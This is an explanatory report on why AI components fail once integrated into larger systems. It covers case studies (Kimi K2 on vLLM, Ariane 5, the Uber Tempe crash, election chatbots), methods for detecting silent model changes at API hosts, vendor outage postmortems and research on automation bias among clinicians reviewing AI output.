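| Preprocessing | Another program has already cropped and brightened each image | The hospital's software skips that step |
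| Missing or late data | A blank means that nobody ordered the test | The laboratory is running late |
| Interpretation of outputs | Staff use the score only to rank patients | Another program treats a score of 60 as a 60% risk |
| Other safety functions | A separate alarm is switched on | The installer silences it to avoid duplicate alerts |

The most dangerous of these failures produce believable values. If a hospital records a 70-kilogram patient's weight as 154 pounds, a dosing program that works in kilograms will read it as 154 kilograms. That weight is high but possible, so a check for impossible values wouldn't catch the error. If the program calculates doses in proportion to weight, it will suggest about 2.2 times the right dose.

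A failure can also remove the evidence that would reveal it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that an internal setting switched off safety filters on one route into Anthropic's models for eleven months and also switched off the logging of what the filters would have caught.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

Kimi K2 is a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Anyone can download it and run it with vLLM, free software for serving models to users. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of trying to reproduce Moonshot's results with vLLM.

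The test was about tool calls. When a model needs to search the web, for example, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. vLLM extracts the request from the model's text so that another program can carry it out. vLLM also prepares the model's input, using a chat template supplied with the model to turn the whole conversation into one long text with markers that show who is speaking.

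The engineer used about 4,000 requests from Moonshot's test for companies that host the model. The model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's own service, and all were valid. In the first run on vLLM, it made only 248, of which 218 were valid. The model therefore never attempted most of the missing calls.

The main fault was that vLLM dropped a setting that Kimi's template needs. The setting makes the template end the text with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the text stops after the user's message, and the model continues in plain prose instead of starting a reply. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the settings that a template's code listed by name. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM discarded it without an error message. The engineer found this by building the text outside vLLM and sending it straight to the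 model, which fixed most of the failures. The Kimi team then listed the setting by name, and the engineer submitted a change to vLLM so that it would also pass on standard settings when a template's code accepts them through a catch-all.

Another fault appeared in conversations where the model had already called a tool without writing any accompanying text. vLLM converted the empty text string for that turn into its standard internal form, a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template was written to handle only strings, so it copied the list into the prompt as literal characters, including the brackets, which confused the model. The Kimi team changed the template to handle both strings and lists.

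The remaining fault was in vLLM's parser, the code that extracts tool calls from the model's output. Kimi's official label for a call combines the tool's name and a number in the form "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote only "search:2". Without the full stop, the parser discarded the whole call, even when the rest of it was correct. According to the Kimi team, the model often picks up the wrong form from labels that a different system has left in the conversation. Moonshot's service rewrites all the old labels before passing them to the model. The Kimi team advised other hosts to do the same, and the engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser. Repairing the other two faults had already made the bad labels rarer.

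vLLM gives two different results for the repaired system. Its results table has 1,007 valid calls out of 1,325, with 318 errors, while the text below the table has 971 valid calls and 316 errors. On either count the number of valid calls had more than quadrupled, but it was still well below 1,286, and about a quarter of the calls were invalid. By the table's figures, the model also failed to make a call in about 15% of the cases that needed one.

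In some of the remaining errors, the model called a tool that was not available in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with an extra component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the available tools. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

Moonshot's figure of zero errors was accurate, but it measured the model together with the label rewriting and the Enforcer, and anyone who downloads Kimi K2 gets only the model. This is one engineer's experience with one model and one version of vLLM, so the size of the drop may be unusual. The way it happened probably isn't, since vLLM's security rule, its internal list format and Kimi's catch-all were all reasonable choices that didn't work together. A deployer that watched only for crashes would have noticed almost nothing, because the first run accounts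 for 3,997 responses to the 4,000 requests, the same number the system completed after the repairs.

### Ariane 5

Integration failures long predate language models, and official inquiries have examined some of them in far more detail than any AI vendor has published. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a navigation unit that was almost the same as the one on Ariane 4, particularly in its software.

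One of the unit's calculations converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the number went over the limit and the conversion failed. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they believed it was physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and because they wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80% of its capacity.

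The calculation served no purpose by then. It helped align the unit before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for a while after lift-off so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure, but the project kept the feature, presumably to avoid changing software that worked.

The rocket could have survived the failed conversion, but the specification required the unit to shut down after any error, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and a backup can take over. The backup had identical hardware and software, and it had stopped for the same reason in the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The main unit then sent a diagnostic code, which the rocket's central computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that air pressure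 tore it apart.

The Ariane 5 inquiry board notes that the supplier of the inertial reference unit had only followed its specification. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification, which also didn't mention that the unit assumed a limit on horizontal speed. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against the new trajectory. It wanted suppliers of critical equipment to declare such limits, much as a car part's safety manual lists the part's assumptions.

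### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but that system switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives two technical reasons for this arrangement. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. Those were good reasons not to run the two systems together as they were, but Uber did not fully replace what it had switched off. Its own system held back braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because the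 company worried about false alarms. If the maximum braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the real crash. Volvo has an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, so its system might have done worse on the road. Even so, the simulation suggests that the car had lost a valuable protection.

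Uber's software also failed internally, because the part that predicted the woman's path needed a stable label for her and didn't get one. The sensors detected her in good time, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software then labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the path predictor stopped using the record of where she had been and treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane. The software didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

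The NTSB also found that the car's operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe by paying attention. Uber's design relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact instead of at the start of the one-second delay. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving, so the conflict between the two could evidently be solved.

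### A chatbot with and without the product around it

A chatbot's developer may put some of its safeguards in the product around the model, so someone who tests or buys the model alone can miss them. This became a point of dispute before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had asked seven AI services common voter questions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were inaccurate or outdated on a stated fact, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three voting answers from Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from OpenAI's ChatGPT.

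According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The testers said they got comparable results on the web interface that ordinary users see.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible given how the product is designed. The company describes an election banner that directs users to a nonpartisan voting resource, and a web search function that users or developers can turn on or off. Claude learned from a fixed set of data, so without search it won't know about a deadline that officials changed afterwards. But if the web interface did about as badly, missing safeguards can't account for most of the errors. Someone could settle this by asking both interfaces the same questions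 on the same days and recording whether Claude searched the web each time.

Meta made a broader version of this objection in 2024, when a spokesman dismissed the findings of an earlier election test as "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror what a person would typically experience with a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). That may be a fair complaint about a test meant for the public, but a deployer is often in the same position as the testers. If it buys access through a developer interface and has to switch on or build the safeguards itself, it needs to know about poor results on that interface.

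### How errors compound

Many AI systems work in steps. One component reads a letter, another finds the dates in it, a third looks up the relevant rule, and so on. If each of five steps succeeds 98% of the time, and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds

0.98⁵ = 0.904

or 90.4% of the time. With ten steps the figure is 81.7%, and with fifty it is 36.4%. For a five-step chain to succeed 98% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

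Steps fail independently when a failure at one doesn't change the chance of failure at the others. In practice, difficult cases tend to be difficult for several steps. Suppose five steps each fail on 20 of 1,000 letters. If they all fail on the same 20 illegible letters, 980 letters (98%) still get through. If each step fails on a different 20, only 900 (90%) get through. The 90.4% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case, provided that each step does succeed on 98% of the letters.

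The calculation most often misleads when that proviso doesn't hold. A vendor usually measures a step's success rate on clean inputs, but in the chain the step receives the previous step's output. The exact calculation multiplies the success rates each step achieves on the inputs it actually receives, given that all earlier steps have succeeded. If poor connections lower that rate to 90% at every step, a five-step chain succeeds only 59% of the time. A single connection caused a far larger loss for Kimi K2.

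Errors can also cause more errors. On vLLM, a badly formed label in the conversation made the model more likely to write another one. Conversations with an error therefore contain more errors than they would if errors were independent. The share of conversations with no errors stays the same, because the effect begins only after the first error. A later step can also reduce errors, for example by detecting an impossible date and correcting it.

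Assuming that backups fail independently makes a system look much safer than it is. If a navigation unit fails on one flight in 1,000, two independent units would both fail on one flight in a million. Ariane 5's two units ran the same software on the same flight, so whatever stopped one was likely to stop the other. If every failure were shared, both units would fail on one flight in 1,000, and the second would add no protection. A deployer that buys a second AI model to check the first has the same problem if both learned from the same data.

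### Why testing every part is not enough

Anyone who tests a component on its own has to satisfy its assumptions by giving it inputs in the right format at the right time and reading its outputs correctly. Otherwise the results would reveal little about the component. The test can then show that the component works as promised when its assumptions hold, but not that they hold in the deployer's system.

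In principle, engineers can close this gap by reasoning alone. If the other parts guarantee everything that each part assumes, the whole system has to work. This method is powerful when people can write complete contracts, but it doesn't cover assumptions that nobody has written down. Some questions also involve more than one part. For example, perfect tests of Volvo's and Uber's systems separately would not have settled which one should control the brakes.

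Ariane's engineers tested the navigation unit rigorously on its own and simulated complete flights many times, but the simulations used specially written software in place of the real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but dropped that plan in 1992. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for that decision but saw a "definite risk" in treating separate tests, or earlier use on Ariane 4, as proof that the unit would work. It also found that feeding the real unit simulated signals for the planned flight would have exposed the fault. The substitute software couldn't expose it because it didn't contain the faulty conversion.

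To test the whole system, a deployer runs the component with the real records, serving software and settings, and checks the system's final output. The deployer can do most of this in a silent trial, in which the component runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs.

An easier first step is to run the vendor's own test cases through the deployer's installation, as the vLLM engineer did. Because both sides run the same cases, a large gap in results points to the connections or settings rather than to different test cases. A small gap may not indicate a fault. Moonshot's standard and "Turbo" services differed by about 1% on the same test, with 1,286 and 1,301 valid calls.

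Tests of the parts are still useful. A failed test of the whole system often doesn't show where the fault is, and the vLLM engineer found the main fault only by bypassing a layer of the software. A test of the whole system also covers only the situations that come up during it. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the software still made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. To be sure of finding that fault, somebody would have had to stage such a crossing on a test track.

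## How a component can change after it has been tested

A test of a whole system shows how it worked on the day of the test. A program that a hospital runs on its own computers stays the same after the test until somebody installs an update. But most deployers of language models reach them over the internet through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The model runs on the vendor's or a hosting company's computers, and either company can change it without the deployer doing anything.

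The vendor may train the model further or rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each user's message. A host may quantize the model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. Software may send some requests to a different model, or a fault may corrupt the intended model's answers.

### One name, several models

A model can change while the name that a deployer writes into its software stays the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced it several times. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives this example in a study of seven hosts and nine companies that serve their own models. All nine companies offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a version that customers could lock their software to, and only two published a central list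 of the current version behind each general name.

None of the companies published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in the published safety tests. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. The study covers what companies disclose, so it can't show how often they make changes without telling anyone.

### Kimi K2 at outside hosts

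Anyone can download Kimi K2, but running it is expensive. According to *Threat-Model-Driven Verification of Vendor-Hosted LLM APIs* (2026), Moonshot's guide lists a minimum of 16 GPUs (specialised processors) for one common configuration, so many deployers rent the model from a host.

After complaints about tool calls, Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to its own service and to outside hosts of its K2 model in November 2025. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives two measures for each host: the share of tool calls in a valid format, and an F1 score for whether the host's copy called tools on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Because the model's output is partly random, Moonshot's own service averaged only 84% on the F1 score when the company ran it repeatedly. Moonshot therefore accepted any F1 score above 80%.

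| Host of Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | Valid tool calls | Agreement with Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, NovitaAI | 100% | At least 80% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | At least 80% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | At least 80% |
| Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud, Together | 72–73% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 84.5% | 50.6% |

A deployer that checked only the format would have found no errors in Groq's calls. A host's result with one model also did not reliably predict its result with another. DeepInfra made no invalid calls with this version, but 13% of its calls were invalid with Kimi K2 Thinking, a related model that Moonshot tested on the same day.

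Moonshot competes with these hosts and judges them by how closely they resemble its own service. But it published the test program and half of the requests, so a host could check its own result. Some of the differences probably come from connection faults like those the vLLM engineer fixed.

In 2026 Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a broader check with six tests, together with its Kimi K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many of the earlier complaints to wrong decoding settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. Further testing found less obvious differences at many hosts.

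| Test | What the service has to do | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-Verification | Enforce the required settings | Wrong or ignored decoding settings |
| OCRBench | Read text in images (about five minutes) | A broken connection for images |
| MMMU Pro | Answer questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME2025 | Solve competition mathematics at length | Memory faults and damage from quantization that short answers hide |
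| K2VV ToolCall | Call tools | Calls at the wrong time or in an invalid format |
| SWE-Bench | Complete whole programming tasks | Failures that build up over many steps |

A service has to pass the first test before the others begin. A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. That is reasonable for a host about to offer the model, but too much for most deployers to repeat every week. Moonshot also has not released the SWE-Bench test, so outsiders can run only five of the six tests.

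### Model equality testing

Benchmarks show whether a service does particular tasks well. Model equality testing checks whether the service gives the same range of answers as a trusted copy of the model, the reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed this procedure:

1. Choose some prompts, ideally from the work the deployer wants done.
2. Send each prompt several times to the reference and to the service, with the same settings.
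3. Calculate how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character.
4. Combine these similarities into a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Shuffle all the answers, split them into two random groups and calculate the distance again. Many repetitions show what distances chance alone produces.
6. Conclude that the service differs if its distance is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones.

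The distance in the fourth step is

distance = average similarity within the reference's answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The reference answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the service gives each half the time. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two service answers with probability 0.5, and a reference answer and a service answer with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If both gave each colour with the same probability, the distance would be zero. An estimate from 20 answers each would still quite often be as large as 0.08 by chance, but an estimate from 2,000 each almost never would.

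In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (points of access to a model) at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. Each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the models Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's. Every endpoint at Azure, DeepInfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together. The models and services are now old, so these results are no guide to choosing a host today.

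A failed equality test doesn't show that a service is worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies.

Later methods need fewer answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that takes one answer per prompt from the service and finds its rank among many answers from a reference model. If the service is running the same model, every rank is equally likely.

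A deployer can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones, which requires no reference copy. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the letter "x" and record the probabilities it gives to the most likely next words. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found, for example, nine likely changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, reveal these probabilities. The method also detects changes too small to matter to most users.

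### Why honest hosts can fail

Hosts choose their own temperature, penalties for repeated words and default system prompt, often without documenting them. These settings change the answers even when the host is serving the right model. A test that accepts only one configuration will wrongly flag honest hosts, but allowing for every reasonable configuration may let a real substitution go undetected.

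Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, distinguish a change of settings from a second model handling some of the requests by how the differences are spread across the answers. A change of settings shifts all the answers together, while a second model produces individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. Their method calculates how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations out. It raises an alarm if this count exceeds what legitimate configurations normally produce.

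They tested the method on 26 honest endpoints that served two recent open models, using 200 requests per audit. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated services that answered 10% of requests with a different model, and the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the detection rates were 42%, 33% and close to zero. When they calibrated Gao and colleagues' method to allow for the same legitimate configurations, it detected none of the 10% substitutions they tried it on.

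The audit results depend heavily on which configurations the calibration treats as legitimate. The developer of one of the two models serves it with a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words that have already appeared. When Mei and colleagues left such penalties out of the calibration, the method flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits on short answers.

The definition of an honest host is open to dispute. Mei and colleagues excluded endpoints serving heavily quantized, 4-bit models from the 26, and on longer answers the method flagged one of the excluded endpoints in more than half of audits. That is a false alarm only if the customer regards a 4-bit copy as the same model.

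Other recent tests use different thresholds for what counts as a difference. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, compared 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model and found differences in 14, which they attribute to numerical precision and low-level software. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". In 10 of 34 pairs of hosts, the answers differed enough to look as if they came from different models. These figures don't measure how often hosts cheat. For a deployer, a detected difference is mainly a good reason to rerun its own accuracy test.

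### Anthropic's accounts of degraded service

Vendors can also make a component worse by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three more problems that affected the company's programming assistant and related products in spring 2026.

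| Cause | Began | Fixed or reversed | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Misconfigured servers put stray characters into answers, such as Thai in English text | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | No share given |
| A compiler fault sometimes discarded the most probable next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | No share given |
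| Claude Code reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | No share given |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | No share given |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic began to fix it. Users complained from early August, but the company couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual ones, and it began investigating only late in the month. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that engineers had found the causes. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

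A deployer would probably have missed the routing fault at first too. Suppose it retested the model on 500 cases, and misrouting turned a right answer into a wrong one half the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, accuracy would fall by 0.4 percentage points, or two cases, which is well within chance variation. In the worst hour, it would fall by eight points, or 40 cases. Some customers were also affected more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests tended to go there too. The risk also depended on where a customer bought the model, since the misrouted share on Amazon's cloud never exceeded 0.18%.

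The 2026 problems were in the product around the model, and the API was unaffected. Anthropic had tested the length limit for several weeks without seeing a loss, and found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were also using different builds from the public. It also describes an independent audit of 6,852 session files by a user, Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. The symptoms she reported broadly match Anthropic's account, though the company did not confirm every claim. Anthropic also says it never lowers quality to cope with demand, but outsiders have no good way to check this.

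### Updates and the tested version

Refusing all updates would be a mistake. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model was much better than version 1, and the repairs to Claude were also changes that no customer had tested. But an update that improves a component on average can still make it worse at one deployer's task, or shift its scores so that the old threshold no longer works. The case for testing an update before using it is stronger when an unnoticed error could do more harm.

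Version pinning means requesting a particular dated version of a model instead of a general name that the vendor redirects to newer versions over time. It is easy and usually worth doing, but it doesn't prevent every change. The 2025 faults affected even specific, named versions of Claude, because the problem was in the servers. Pinning also only postpones a change of version, since vendors eventually retire old ones.

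Advance notice gives a deployer time to test. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, points out that vendors announce when they will retire a model but don't always publish changes to one still in service. A contract could require notice of changes to the model, system prompt, filters, precision and routing, and a period when the old and new versions are both available. The deployer should also check that it is allowed to test the service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine vendors had terms that restrict benchmarking, or that restrict competitive use in ways that could discourage benchmarking.

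The deployer can then run the old and new versions on a fixed set of its own cases. Suppose that, out of 500 cases, the new version gets 25 wrong that the old one got right, and gets 10 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by only three points. But if the versions were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that got any of those 35 cases wrong, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 2% of the time. Reading the 25 new errors can also help, since they may all involve one kind of case.

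*AI Assurance* recommends running a fixed set of tests continuously, because a vendor may change a model without notice. In its example, a travel assistant stops following an instruction to list non-stop flights first. No error message appears, and the company finds out weeks later from falling satisfaction scores. The deployer should test changes to its own prompts separately, or it won't know whether the prompts or the model caused a difference. It also needs to add new cases to the set as its own work changes.

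In the United States, a company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a significant change to a cleared medical device, which discourages frequent updates. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without another submission. A plan might, for instance, let a vendor retrain a lung-nodule detector for new scanners as long as its sensitivity stays above 90% on a specified test. Using the detector for a different disease would require a new review.

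Such a plan lists the changes a hospital can expect and the standard each must meet. But the vendor runs the tests, usually on cases from elsewhere, so an update can meet the plan's standard and still do worse than the previous version on images from the hospital's own scanners. The hospital can ask the vendor to announce each update made under the plan, then rerun its own test cases before switching.

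## When people reviewing the outputs catch errors and when they do not

Many deployers have a person check each output before anyone acts on it. This can protect against every problem described so far, because a doctor who recognises a wrong suggestion can ignore it, whatever caused the error. But reviewers catch some errors reliably and miss others, depending largely on what they have to check the output against.

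Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research linking it to two kinds of mistake. A radiologist makes an error of commission by marking a healthy scan as suspicious because the software did, and an error of omission by missing a tumour because the software didn't flag it.

### The mammography experiment

The best-known measurement comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. To build trust, the researchers gave correct suggestions for the first 10 mammograms, then wrong ones for 12 of the next 40. *Augmentation or erosion?*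 (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these percentages should not be applied directly to hospitals because the AI system was simulated.

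Very experienced readers did no worse with false AI marks than without them in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked at scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks and in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated it as clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

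### Trials since 2025

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

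Reviewers can also resist wrong advice, but sometimes they resist correct advice too. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 sets. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians, nearly all fully trained in dermatology, also answered 16 questions each, first alone and then with answers from CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical sources.

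| | Küper and colleagues | Chanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right | 10.0% | 64.3% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 63% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 65% | 82.6% |

The dermatologists in Küper's study avoided most of the AI's mistakes by ignoring most of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. They would have scored 79% if they had followed it every time. The scoring somewhat overstates how much they ignored the advice, because they answered on a sliding scale, and someone who moved halfway towards a correct suggestion could still be marked wrong. But a hospital that bought this component and had these dermatologists review its outputs would have gained very little from it.

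*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) also shows that reviewers can make errors by rejecting AI outputs. Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They were right 95.9% of the time when they then accepted its diagnosis, but only 31.7% of the time when they rejected it. Telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore make a good component less useful. A deployer needs reviewers to reject the incorrect outputs specifically, so reviewers need some way to identify them.

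### What makes errors harder to catch

Rare errors are probably harder to catch than common ones. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on medical consultations, observes that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. A reviewer who approves everything from a component that is 99% accurate will be right 99% of the time, and could go for days without seeing a mistake. Experiments seldom reproduce such low error rates, because each participant would have to read hundreds of cases. In the mammography, dermatology-image and Pakistani studies, between a fifth and a half of the suggestions were wrong in the part of each study that tested whether participants resisted wrong suggestions.

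The evidence on time pressure is limited. The Pakistani trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, lists busy clinics and tiredness among the factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial didn't vary either of them. Too little time may well make review worse, but the trial's doctors had more than 12 minutes per case and were still misled, so having enough time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors.

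Fluent writing is another plausible reason reviewers miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that assured language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but it found no study that tested this directly. The closest evidence is about citations. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians in their study whether CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

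The numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may also have been the hardest to catch. Still, the result makes sense, because a citation looks like outside evidence even though the component chose it. A component that has misunderstood a question can easily find a real source that fits the misunderstanding.

Reviewers catch more errors when they can easily check an answer by other means. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone, though other studies found that explanations increased over-reliance. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also helps, but it isn't a complete solution, since Chanda's physicians had all decided first.

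People may not correct an AI's error even when they see good evidence against it, if that evidence arrives slowly. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome of each decision immediately, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They also rated it as more effective in the first group (69.5 against 51 on a scale of 100, where the right answer was 50 for both).

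The labels looked accurate because physicians had followed them. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because fewer of the others got the drug. To notice that the drug worked equally well in both groups, a physician would have had to compare only the treated patients in each. The same could happen with a hospital's risk score if staff give more care to the patients it flags.

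Staff can accept a component's output even when they trust it less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Surveying staff about trust is therefore a poor substitute for counting the outputs they accept.

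### Why a confident answer is a poor signal

Reviewers can't count on a language model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Some models usually do, but others usually guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that measures both a model's knowledge and its ability to recognise gaps in that knowledge. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs the test, takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm calls this the hallucination rate.

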